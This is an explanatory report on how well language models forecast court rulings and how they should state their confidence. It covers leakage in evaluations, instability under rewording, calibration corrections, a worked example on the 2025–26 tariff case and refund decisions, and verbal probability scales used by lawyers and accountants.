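| Three legal products on *Chatrie*, in the National Law Review | At least 12 days before the ruling | No |
| Stillwell and Harrington on OT2025 | Using models released before the term's first argument | Only through web search or other material supplied later |
| Isgur on OT2024 | Date and model not given | Yes |
| Jenkins on the California Supreme Court | Summer 2025, on the court's latest 25 cases | Possibly |

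Kirk Jenkins, an appellate lawyer, gave two versions of ChatGPT only the oral argument transcripts from 25 California Supreme Court cases and asked them to predict the outcome and the vote (*Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?*, 2025). The test is useful because it isolates what a model can learn from the judges' questions, and because hardly anyone has tested models on a state court. But with only 25 cases, if a model got 70% right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

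Leakage is a likely explanation for the highest score in this field. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the legal question and a summary of the facts from each of 110 Supreme Court cases, but no briefs, transcript or information about the justices. The models agreed with the Court 91% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

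Zheng and colleagues chose only cases with a dissent, so these should have been hard to predict. Stiglitz's model got 82% right in a term that included many unanimous rulings, and it was given far more information. The difference is that the Court had decided all 110 cases by June 2025 and the models date from 2026, so their training data probably included the rulings. Some of the 91% may reflect legal skill, but nobody can tell how much. Zheng and colleagues used the figure as a baseline for another experiment, not as a measure of forecasting.

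Other impressive results come from asking a model to decide cases rather than forecast rulings. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes an experimenter who gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in every case the Court had decided so far that term, asked it to rule on them, and found that it "consistently decides cases correctly". Even without leakage, this would show that the model reasons like a competent judge, not that it can predict how nine particular judges will vote.

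A language model's view of how a case should be decided can differ from how the Court decides it. According to Smith, SCOTUSbot answered confidently that Trump should have lost the 2024 presidential immunity case 7–2 or 9–0, though the Court had ruled for him 6–3. A user who wants a forecast should therefore ask "How will the justices vote?" rather than "Who is right?", and an assistant should notice which question it has answered.

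### Where a model's probability comes from

There are three ways to get a probability out of a language model, and they can give very different numbers for the same case.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes "70%" the same way it writes any other text. The number can reflect real reasoning about the case, but nothing in the process guarantees that events the model calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

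Another way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which can differ because language models generate text partly at random. If seven out of ten answers are "reverse", the result is 70%, but that may not be the right confidence to report.

The last way is to read the probabilities the model calculates as it writes. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A researcher with access to these numbers can see how much probability the model gave to "reverse" and how much to "affirm". A user of an ordinary chat service usually can't see them, and neither can the assistant while it is answering.

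Suppose a model states a 70% chance of reversal. It also answers "reverse" all ten times it is asked for the more likely outcome, and it gives the token "reverse" a probability of 0.98. These numbers are consistent, because a forecaster who believes reversal is 70% likely should name it as the more likely outcome every time. FantasySCOTUS players can be unanimous about a close case for the same reason. Only the 70% estimates how likely the Court is to reverse, since the ten answers and the token probability measure how likely the model is to answer "reverse".

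The gap can grow when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If its reasoning ends with "so the Court will probably reverse", the token probability of the answer "reverse" will be close to 1, however uncertain the case is.

The count of answers also depends on a setting called temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of words is. If a model would give an answer with probability p at a temperature of 1, and only two answers are possible, then at temperature T it gives that answer with probability

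p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With p at 0.70 and the temperature T at 0.5, the result is 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or 84%. With T close to zero, the model would give the same answer nearly every time, so agreement between runs would rise from 70% to almost 100% without any new information about the case.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, warn against treating token probabilities as confidence. In one of their examples, an artist fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The question is whether insurance against "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source" covers the loss. GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 85 percentage points higher than for "not covered", but 17% of people who answered the same question thought the policy covered it.

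The stated number is the best starting point for a forecast because it is the only one of the three that refers to the ruling. Repeated runs are still a useful check on it. If an assistant says 70% in one run and 40% in the next, it should not present either number to the user as firm.

### When rewording changes the answer

The insurance example comes from the largest study of how consistently models answer legal questions. Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, each in nine wordings. The plainest version asked whether ordinary speakers of English would say that the policy covers the person, "yes or no". Others swapped the order of "yes" and "no", offered lettered options, or asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was covered. The facts of each dispute stayed the same, so a reliable model should have reached the same conclusion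 all nine times.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same conclusion in all nine wordings. GPT-4 accounted for five of those 9, and it gave the same answer to at least eight wordings in about half of the disputes. Some smaller models' answers hardly changed with the facts, and three of these models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the plain wording.

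Certain wordings caused most of the inconsistency. For each dispute, the researchers identified the conclusion each model reached most often across the nine versions of the question. The plain question led to the less common conclusion 9% of the time, while "do you disagree" led to it 61% of the time. A few versions could confuse people too, such as one asking whether the model disagreed that the person was *not* covered. Even after the researchers excluded the four most troublesome wordings, only a third of the model and dispute combinations gave consistent answers.

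These rates almost certainly overstate the problem for an assistant in December 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other models were small or had little training beyond the basic stages. The researchers also judged each model by the first word of its answer, which left no room to reason. They tested how models interpret contracts, not how they forecast rulings. The method still applies, since anyone can reword a question and check whether the answer changes.

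Repeating a question word for word is a much weaker check than rewording it. Zheng and colleagues ran each of their experiments three times, and the share of cases in which a model sided with the Court typically varied by less than two percentage points between runs. Models can therefore give steady results for one wording even if rewording the question changes them. An assistant that gets ten similar answers from ten samples of the same prompt may have measured only its consistency on that prompt.

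Unstable answers also allow what Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping", where someone with an interest in the result keeps rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. A user can do this unintentionally by asking a leading question. The model should give the same probability that the court will find the search illegal whether the user asks "Don't you agree the search was illegal?" or "Was the search lawful?"

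### Forecasting in general in late 2026

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting world events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answered the same questions from May to August 2026 and tied statistically. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

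There appears to be no published score for these systems on court rulings, or on law as a separate category. Their overall results suggest that a good AI system can forecast a ruling about as well as a skilled person who isn't a specialist. This evidence is indirect, because a system could forecast elections and prices well and still expect too many ideological splits. The bots are also built specifically for forecasting, so a chat assistant that answers from memory in a few seconds may do much worse, even if it uses the same underlying model.

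Good forecasting also doesn't guarantee that a model knows when it lacks a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, guessed on 59% of such questions at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

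A forecast of a ruling depends on facts such as which lower court ruled, what question the justices agreed to decide and whether they have heard argument. If a model wrongly treats a pending petition as granted, its estimate may start from a base rate of 75% instead of about 5%, and skilled reasoning afterwards won't correct the error. An assistant should therefore get the facts from the docket before forecasting.

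### Correcting a model's forecast

The evidence on models' mistakes suggests several corrections, and an assistant or its developer can apply them without training a new model.

One way to improve a model's forecast is to ask for the probability several times, in different words, and average the results. Averaging cancels some of the errors that a particular wording introduces, just as it cancels some individual errors in human crowds. Averaging across models also seems to help. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* cites research in which the pooled forecasts of several language models rivalled those of a human crowd, though on only 30 questions. The gain will be smaller if every answer comes from the same model, because the answers share the same biases. For example, if a model tends to predict ideological splits, the average of a hundred samples will still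 predict one.

The different wordings should include one that asks about the opposite outcome. Suppose an assistant, asked in separate conversations, gives reversal or vacatur a 70% chance, affirmance 45%, and every other ending 5%. These outcomes cover all the possibilities, so their chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 lowers the chance of reversal or vacatur to about 58%. The excess also suggests that the assistant's first answer depended on how the question was asked.

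Another correction is to make the strongest case for the other side before settling on a number. The evidence for this is mixed. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that lawyers who first listed reasons they might fail were no less confident than those who didn't. Models may respond better, based on the experiment that Zheng and colleagues compared with their baseline. They used a justice's earlier opinions to describe the justice's legal philosophy to the models, without giving the name, and asked how that justice would answer the question in the case.

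| What the models received | Correct for justices in the majority | Correct for dissenters | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and question only | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| Facts, question and the justice's philosophy | 83% | 41% | 62% |

Without the description, a model gave the same answer for both sides, so it was right about only one of them and its overall accuracy was bound to be 50%. With the description, the models became much better at predicting dissents and slightly worse at predicting the majority, so they can change their first answer when they have a specific reason to. But they still missed most of the dissents, and the cases were old. For a pending case, an assistant could draft a short opinion for each side, in the style of a justice who might write it, before giving a probability. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves forecasts of pending rulings.

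Forecasts of the vote need to be wider. An assistant should spread its probability over several possible splits, and it can do this by mixing its own estimate with the base rate:

final estimate = w × model's estimate + (1 − w) × base rate

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the model's estimate should get. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a gun case will end 6–3. With w = 0.5 and the OT2024 base rates, the forecast changes as follows.

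| Vote | Model's estimate (invented) | OT2024 base rate | Final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 6–3 | 70% | 15% | 42.5% |
| Anything else | 20% | 43% | 31.5% |

A 6–3 vote is still the most likely result, but the assistant would no longer say it expects one, because there is a 57.5% chance of a different result. SCOTUSbot's misses in *Barbara* and *Cook* are a reason to widen the forecast in both directions instead of just adding votes to the majority. If the user only needs to know who will win, the assistant can leave out the split.

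A weighted average pulls a model's forecast towards the base rate. If the model gives reversal a 90% chance and the base rate is 70%, equal weights produce 80%. The case for averaging is strongest when the model has no track record, because a confident argument is easy to write and may contain little information beyond how often the Court usually reverses.

Pulling every forecast toward the middle would be a mistake, though, because it would make some reliable forecasts worse. The most confident forecasts in the study of ordinary lawsuits by Lera and colleagues were right at least 95% of the time, and Stiglitz's model was never wrong when it gave a case outcome a probability of at least 75%. The right weight depends on how well the system has forecast similar cases, and developers can estimate that weight only by recording the system's forecasts and comparing them with the rulings. Until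 they have done so, equal weights are a cautious guess, and an assistant can depart from them when the docket gives a concrete reason, such as a defendant who has never responded.

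## Building a probability: the 2025–26 tariff case worked through

In mid-November 2025, the owner of a company that imports kitchenware from China asks an assistant whether the Supreme Court will strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs, and whether to act now to protect a refund. The company has paid $200,000 in these tariffs since February. This example uses the real court case with an invented owner and dollar amount.

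Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. One set, from February 2025, covered goods from Canada, Mexico and China and was based on an emergency over illegal drugs. Another, announced in April, taxed almost all imports at 10% or more because of the trade deficit. The Act does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

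Challengers sued in two courts, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Two small businesses won a preliminary injunction from a federal trial court in Washington. Five others, joined by 12 states, won *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump* in the Court of International Trade, which specialises in customs disputes. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, with four judges dissenting. The justices took both cases in September and heard them together on 5 November.

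All three courts had ruled against the government, but the importer still had to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the lower courts had stayed their rulings until the justices decided. The assistant could state as fact that the tariffs were still due.

### Combining a base rate with a market price

The Supreme Court had reversed about 73% of the cases in its latest full term. The government had lost in the courts below, so a reversal would be a win for the government, and by that base rate its chance was about 73%.

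Traders disagreed. Kalshi and Polymarket opened contracts on the case on 2 September, and for two months prices mostly implied a 40% to 50% chance that the government would win. The main briefs hardly changed those prices. The implied chance was about 40% on the morning of the argument, fell to 18% while the government's lawyer was still speaking, and settled near 25%.

One way to combine two probabilities is to average their log-odds:

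log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

combined log-odds = w × log-odds(market) + (1 − w) × log-odds(base rate)

Here w is the weight on the market. With a weight of 0.8, the calculation is

0.8 × (−1.10) + 0.2 × 0.99 = −0.68

To turn the result back into a probability, use

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.68) = 0.34

or 34%. An ordinary weighted average would give 35%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters more near 0 and 1. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, an equal average is about 26%, while averaging the log-odds gives 9%. The log-odds method gives more influence to a forecaster who is nearly certain, which helps only if that forecaster has earned it.

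The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are a judgment, and there is a good argument for giving the base rate no weight. Anyone betting on a Supreme Court case can look up how often the Court reverses. If traders have already accounted for the base rate, adding it counts the same evidence twice.

The base rate of reversal is also a poor guide here. Reversals are common partly because the justices tend to take cases whose results they doubt. But they had an obvious reason to take this one whatever they thought of the rulings below, because it concerned a large part of the president's economic policy. In *Learning Resources*, the businesses asked for review even though they had won in the trial court.

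The argument on 5 November explains only part of the disagreement. That day the market's probability of a government win fell from 40% to 25%, which halved the odds from 2:3 to 1:3. Halving the odds implied by the 73% base rate would give 57%, not 25%, so traders must have had other reasons to doubt the government before the argument.

Another possible correction would put the government's chance below 25%, because political prices are often too close to 50%. Le's estimates for contracts about the Trump administration would turn a 25-cent price into a probability between 14% and 36%, depending on the time left. Since the possible corrections go in both directions, an assistant could reasonably stay at 25% or go up to 34%. The calculations below use 30%, which leaves a 70% chance that the government loses.

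### From a ruling to a refund

The owner wants to know about refunds, which a ruling against the tariffs would not guarantee. At the argument, Justice Barrett asked how refunds would work. A lawyer for the importers suggested that the Court could strike down the tariffs without requiring refunds of those already paid, according to Transport Topics' *If Supreme Court Strikes Tariffs, Wall Street Doubts Refunds*.

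Even if the courts ordered refunds, this importer might not qualify. Claybourn (2025) had warned on the legal site Lawfare in September that importers could recover the money only by following strict procedures. The main danger was liquidation, when Customs makes its final calculation of the duty on a shipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential Refunds of Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) says this typically happens 314 days after the goods arrive, and that refunds may be harder to get afterwards. The earliest shipments under the new tariffs would reach that date in mid-December, a month after the owner's question.

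The chance of a refund is therefore a product of three probabilities, in which each one assumes that the step before it has happened:

chance of refund = P(government loses) × P(refunds, if it loses) × P(this importer qualifies, if there are refunds)

Suppose there is an 80% chance of refunds if the government loses. Suppose also the importer has a 90% chance of qualifying if it sues now and a 50% chance if it does nothing. These three figures are assumptions because no dataset supplies them.

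With a lawsuit: 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.50

Without one: 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.28

A second market offered a rough check on the whole chain. Some importers were selling their possible refunds to investment funds, and Transport Topics reported prices of around 10 to 25 cents per dollar of tariffs paid in the week after the argument. Such a price can be well below the probability of repayment, because the buyer may wait years for the money and the importer may go bankrupt first. A fund that wanted to double its money on average would pay 25 cents for a 50% chance of a dollar. The lower quotes suggest some buyers were more pessimistic than the assumed figures, or wanted a larger profit. An assistant that sees such a gap should recheck its assumptions, especially those about what happens after the ruling.

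### Deciding whether to sue

Suing is worth the money if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

amount paid × P(government loses) × P(refunds, if it loses) × improvement in the chance of qualifying > cost of suing

If a simple lawsuit costs $5,000 (another assumption), the expected gain for the kitchenware company is

$200,000 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.40 = $44,800

The lawsuit would be worth filing even if the government were very likely to win. It breaks even when the government's chance of losing is

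5,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.08

or 8%. Every estimate discussed above clears that line easily. Someone who ignored the market and trusted the 73% base rate would still give the government a 27% chance of losing, more than three times the break-even point. The assistant can leave the conflict between the base rate and the market unresolved and still give the owner a clear recommendation.

The recommendation depends much more on whether a lawsuit protects the refund than on the odds of the ruling. If suing raised the chance of qualifying by only four percentage points instead of 40, the expected gain would fall to $4,480, less than the cost of suing. The owner would do better to ask a customs lawyer how much a lawsuit would help than to spend another hour estimating the odds.

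After Costco sued on 28 November, the law firm Snell & Wilmer made a similar case for suing. It argued that importers "do not need to predict" the ruling because they can withdraw a lawsuit later but cannot recover a lost right to a refund. A firm that handles such lawsuits has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning holds if the fee is small and there really is a deadline. Costco said that importers had no guarantee of a refund unless they sued (Powel, 2025).

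By the same reasoning, a smaller importer may be better off not suing. For a shop that has paid $10,000, the gain would be at most $10,000 × 0.80 × 0.40, or $3,200, even if the government were certain to lose. The shop could instead consider a protest, a formal objection filed with Customs within 180 days of liquidation. A protest costs less than a lawsuit, but the Congressional Research Service notes some doubt about whether importers could use protests against these tariffs. Shipments worth $2,500 or less generally count as liquidated when the importer pays, so by mid-November the deadline had passed for any that arrived before mid-May.

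### Updating the answer

By January, both the price and the law had changed. Prices on the main exchanges rose to the mid-30s while the Court had still not ruled, then fell back. Prices in a smaller market swung more. *Supreme Court Tariff Odds At 28% Prior To Potential Ruling Tomorrow* (Torres, 2026) lists the government's chance there as 21% on 3 January, 45% on 9 January and 28% on 13 January. The following week it fell from 38% to 26%, according to *Supreme Court's Trump Tariff Decision Traded From 38% to 26% This Week* (Interactive Brokers, 2026).

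The justices published nothing about the case during those weeks. An assistant that combined each day's price with the base rate, using the earlier weights, would have given the government a 51% chance on 9 January and 36% four days later. Averaging prices over a week or more, and across exchanges, avoids most of these swings. An assistant should make an exception when news explains the change, as it did on 5 November.

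The legal change was easier to interpret. In December the trade court held that it could reopen liquidated shipments. It also held that the government could not dispute this after promising not to oppose refunds to the importers who had sued. The ruling made liquidation less of a risk for those importers. The promise did not cover importers who had not sued, and Morrison Foerster's *Recent Lawsuits Underscore the Need for Companies to Act Now* reports dozens of new lawsuits in the days after the ruling.

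On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. It did not discuss refunds, so it did not rule them out. The table shows how the answer to the owner might have changed. All the figures except the 100% are assumptions. The January estimate of a 65% chance that the government loses follows the main exchanges' price.

| Date | Government loses | Refunds, if it loses | Importer qualifies: sued / did not sue | Chance of refund: sued / did not sue |
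| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-November 2025 | 70% | 80% | 90% / 50% | 50% / 28% |
| 13 January 2026 | 65% | 85% | 95% / 50% | 52% / 28% |
| 24 February 2026 | 100% | 90% | 95% / 50% | 86% / 45% |

Between November and January, the government's chance of winning rose, but so did the chance of a refund for an importer that had sued. An assistant that followed only the prediction market would have told the importer that its chance of a refund was falling.

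The ruling settled whether the tariffs were lawful, but much of the uncertainty about refunds remained. *The market for tariff refunds* (Childs, 2026) reports that the price of refund claims rose from about 20 cents on the dollar before the ruling to about 40 cents after it. Bloomberg Law's *Tariff Refund Trades Surge in Price Even as Key Questions Remain* (2026) reports a similar rise, from between 10 and 20 cents to more than 40. If the only change had been that the government's chance of losing rose from about 70% to 100%, a 20-cent claim should have risen to about 29 cents. Buyers must also have become more hopeful that refunds would follow, or more willing to accept the remaining risk.

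### What the justices did with the two judgments

The Supreme Court affirmed the Federal Circuit's judgment in *V.O.S. Selections*. In *Learning Resources*, the case that gave the decision its name, the Court agreed with the businesses about the tariffs but vacated the judgment in their favor because they had sued in the wrong court. Its formal judgment ordered their case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction and awarded them $300 in costs.

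A forecast of "reverse or vacate" would therefore have been wrong about one case and right about the other, although the government lost on the tariffs in both. Kalshi's contract matched the outcome on the tariffs because it named the right case. Under its rules, reproduced in Solflare's *Will the Supreme Court rule in favor of Trump's tariffs?*, the result depended on whether the Court would reverse, vacate or otherwise overturn the Federal Circuit's decision. A contract with the same wording about the *Learning Resources* judgment would have paid the people who had bet on the government.

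The ruling also did not end tariffs. Trump responded with new ones under the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary charge of up to 15% for up to 150 days. If the owner had asked whether import costs would fall, the forecast would have needed another step to estimate what the government would do after losing.

### Who got the money back

Refunds followed, but slowly. In March, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled that every importer who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, and Customs built an online system to handle the claims. After about a month of processing, nearly a third of claims had failed the system's first file check, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by August the government had paid out more than $115 billion of the $166 billion it had collected,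 or about 69%.

Refunds came to depend heavily on whether an importer had sued. In July, Eaton addressed shipments whose liquidation had become final, which the refund system had not covered. *IEEPA Duty Update* (Semmel and Braverman, 2026) explains that his order let Customs repay importers who sued, whatever the liquidation status of their goods, while the government appealed against refunds for everyone. The government has told the Federal Circuit that Supreme Court precedent bars such universal relief, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. That question is still pending in early December 2026, as is a request for refunds to all eligible importers through a class action. The government has until 9 December to answer that request.

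The kitchenware company would have been well placed if it had sued in November 2025. It may not have needed to sue that early, though, since thousands of companies have sued over refunds and the July order does not seem to require a lawsuit filed before the ruling. Paying $5,000 for protection was still sensible in November, when nobody could know that the trade court would be so willing to reopen old shipments.

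An importer that has still not sued faces a two-year limit on this kind of lawsuit, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the limit may run from the date of payment. For tariffs paid in February 2025, the time could run out in February 2027. An assistant answering that importer today should give this date before any forecast of the appeal.

### Was 25% the right number?

A single case cannot show that the market's 25% estimate was well calibrated, as some commentators said after the ruling, because calibration compares estimates with how often events occur across many cases. A government loss is as consistent with an estimate of 5% or 45% as with 25%.

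A single ruling can't show which forecaster had the best judgment, because the most extreme forecast on the winning side always gets the best Brier score. In this case, the 25% forecast scores 0.06, the 34% blend scores 0.12, and the 73% base rate scores 0.53, where lower is better. Someone who had given the government a 1% chance would have scored better than all three, at 0.0001, even though four appeals judges had accepted the government's reading of the law.

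The ruling is still evidence, but it is weak. Suppose someone had thought the government's true chance was equally likely to be 25% or 40%. A loss had a 75% chance of happening in the first case and 60% in the second, so after the ruling this person should be

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.56

or 56% sure that 25% was the better number, up from 50%. The same calculation favours 5% over 25% by just as much.

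It is also unclear which market price to credit with predicting the result. The government's chance of winning was above 40% for much of the autumn, briefly 18% during the argument, and in the mid-30s for part of January. Fox Business' *Prediction market traders bet against Trump's tariffs as Supreme Court ruling looms* reported nearly 32% on Kalshi before the ruling. All these prices favoured the challengers, so the result could be cited in support of any of them.

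## Putting the confidence into words

An assistant that estimates a 70% chance that the government will lose a tariff case still has to choose how to tell an importer. It could write "70%", "about two in three", "probably" or "there's a good chance". Some users would treat all four alike, while others would sue after reading one and do nothing after reading another.

### What developers ask of their assistants

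OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, as a "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. By default, models should express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid figures such as "70% confident" unless the user asks for one or the field conventionally uses them, as weather forecasting does. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" at the guideline level, the level that a developer's or user's wishes override most easily.

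Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It treats deliberate vagueness and needless caveats as faults.

Both companies therefore want assistants to avoid an unqualified "yes" and an unexplained "it depends". But neither document defines "likely" in figures or requires an assistant to define the event it is forecasting. Rules written for factual questions can also work badly for forecasts. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. That ranking makes sense for questions with a known answer, such as the capital of Australia. But suppose an assistant gives reversal a 70% chance in each of ten cases, and the court reverses in seven. The ranking would place the other three forecasts below giving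 no answer, even though the ten together were perfectly calibrated.

Even OpenAI's default allows a number when a user asks about a pending ruling. A user who asks "What are my chances?" is requesting one, and parts of the legal profession already have conventions for answering that question.

### Scales that lawyers already use

American tax lawyers grade their opinions by how well a tax position would hold up if the government challenged it. The Treasury's regulations on accuracy penalties define the lower three of the five levels below, and practitioners added the top two.

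| Level | Test in the regulations | Figure in the regulations | Customary figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable basis | "Significantly higher than not frivolous", and more than merely arguable | None | About 20% |
| Substantial authority | The supporting authorities are substantial compared with the opposing ones | None | About 40% |
| More likely than not | The position would probably survive | Over 50% | Same |
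| Should | None | None | About 70–75% or more |
| Will | None | None | About 90–95% or more |

Only "more likely than not" has an official figure. The figures for other phrases are customary and vary between firms, so an assistant that quotes them should say so.

These levels are meant to show taxpayers what they may safely put on a tax return. A taxpayer who has substantial authority can generally avoid the penalty for understating tax even if a court later rejects the position, so a lawyer can properly approve a position that will probably lose. If an assistant tells a user "there is substantial authority for your view", most tax lawyers would take that to mean the odds are below 50%, but the user will probably think they are likely to win.

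Accountants need a scale of likelihood because companies must report lawsuits they may lose. The US standard, Topic 450-20 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's codification, has three categories. A loss is "probable" if it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between. A company must record a probable loss in its accounts if it can reasonably estimate the amount, and it generally describes a reasonably possible loss in a note. The standard contains no percentages, but by custom many accountants call a loss "probable" if its likelihood is above somewhere around 70% to 80%, and "remote" if it is below about 10%.

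Other professions and other countries use the same word for different odds.

| Who uses "probable" | What it means | Is there a figure in the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US accountants (Topic 450-20) | Likely to occur | No |
| Accountants under the international standard IAS 37 | More likely than not | No, but the test amounts to over 50% |
| US lawyers answering a client's auditors (American Bar Association policy, 1975) | The client's chance of a successful defence is "slight" | No |
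| US intelligence agencies (Directive 203) | Likely | Yes, 55–80% |

A 60% chance of losing a lawsuit counts as a "probable" loss under the international standard, but likely not under American custom. The company's own lawyers, following the bar association's policy, would not call the loss probable. An assistant that reads "the company considers a loss probable" in an annual report has to find out which rules the company follows before turning the phrase into a number.

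England and Wales have the most useful scale for an assistant to imitate. The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013, as amended, sort cases by their prospects of success to help decide whether public money should pay for a lawyer. All the figures below come from the regulations.

| Band | Chance of a successful outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Very good | 80% or more |
| Good | 60% to just under 80% |
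| Moderate | 50% to just under 60% |
| Marginal | 45% to just under 50% |
| Poor | Under 45% |
| Borderline | Disputed law, facts or expert evidence make it impossible to say whether the chance reaches 50% |
| Unclear | Nobody can classify the case yet, but identifiable investigations should make a reliable estimate possible |

Each band sets a different test for the decision. In an ordinary claim for damages, the likely damages must exceed the likely costs if the prospects are very good, be at least twice the costs if they are good, and be at least four times the costs if they are moderate.

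The last two bands, "unclear" and "borderline", separate a lack of research from real doubt. An assistant that has not yet opened the docket should treat the case as unclear and say what it needs to look up. Once it has read everything available, it can no longer honestly call the case unclear. It may be able to call the case borderline, but it can usually say that the chance is close to even, which helps a user more than the label.

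### How differently people read the same word

People disagree about what verbal probabilities mean even when they wrote the sentence together. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

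An assistant should put its figure next to the word, even if its developer publishes a scale on a website, because few users will look the scale up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from its reports to people in 24 countries, and found that readers took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the official meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

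Words can also steer readers toward or away from a choice. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) told some people that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping and told others that it was "quite uncertain" to help. People assigned the two phrases similar probabilities, but most of those who read "some possibility" recommended the treatment, compared with only about a third of those who read "quite uncertain". A litigant may react in the same way to "there's some chance you'll win" and "it's doubtful that you'll win". Stating both probabilities, such as "about 30% that you win and 70% that you lose", leaves less room for that effect.

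### Whether a model's words match its confidence

A model can choose the wrong words for its own level of confidence. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva tested for this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They asked each model the same factual question many times and measured its confidence by how rarely the other answers contradicted the first. A second model rated how decisive the first answer sounded. For an answer that makes one claim, the score is

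faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "The court reversed", which sounds completely certain, but only six of its ten repeated answers agree. The score is 1 − |1.0 − 0.6|, or 0.6. If it had written "The court probably reversed", and readers took that to mean 70% certainty, the score would be 0.9. The models tested mostly sounded decisive even when their answers varied. When they were prompted to express doubt, their hedges did little to distinguish uncertain answers from certain ones.

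Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and colleagues extended this work to more models and kinds of question in *MetaFaith* (2025). Simple prompts asking models to express uncertainty helped only slightly, and some methods for making models' numerical confidence more accurate made the wording less faithful. Prompts that had a model reflect on its own confidence before answering worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

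This measure suits questions about facts but would mislead an assistant that forecasts rulings. A model that puts reversal at 70% may still answer "reverse" every time, so "The court will reverse" would score as the most "faithful" sentence. For a pending ruling, the wording should match the probability the model gives for the outcome.

A simple check is to hide the number and ask another model or a person what probability the rest of the answer suggests. If the assistant's estimate was 70% and readers guess 90%, the explanation needs rewriting.

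### What the wording does to users

Users tend to trust fluent answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to trust.

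An assistant can easily write eight paragraphs on the history of a legal doctrine, and that length may make a 60% forecast feel like a 90% one.

Expressions of doubt also seem to have more effect in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. "I'd put the chance at about 60%" may therefore work better than "the outcome is uncertain", which sounds like a general remark about courts.

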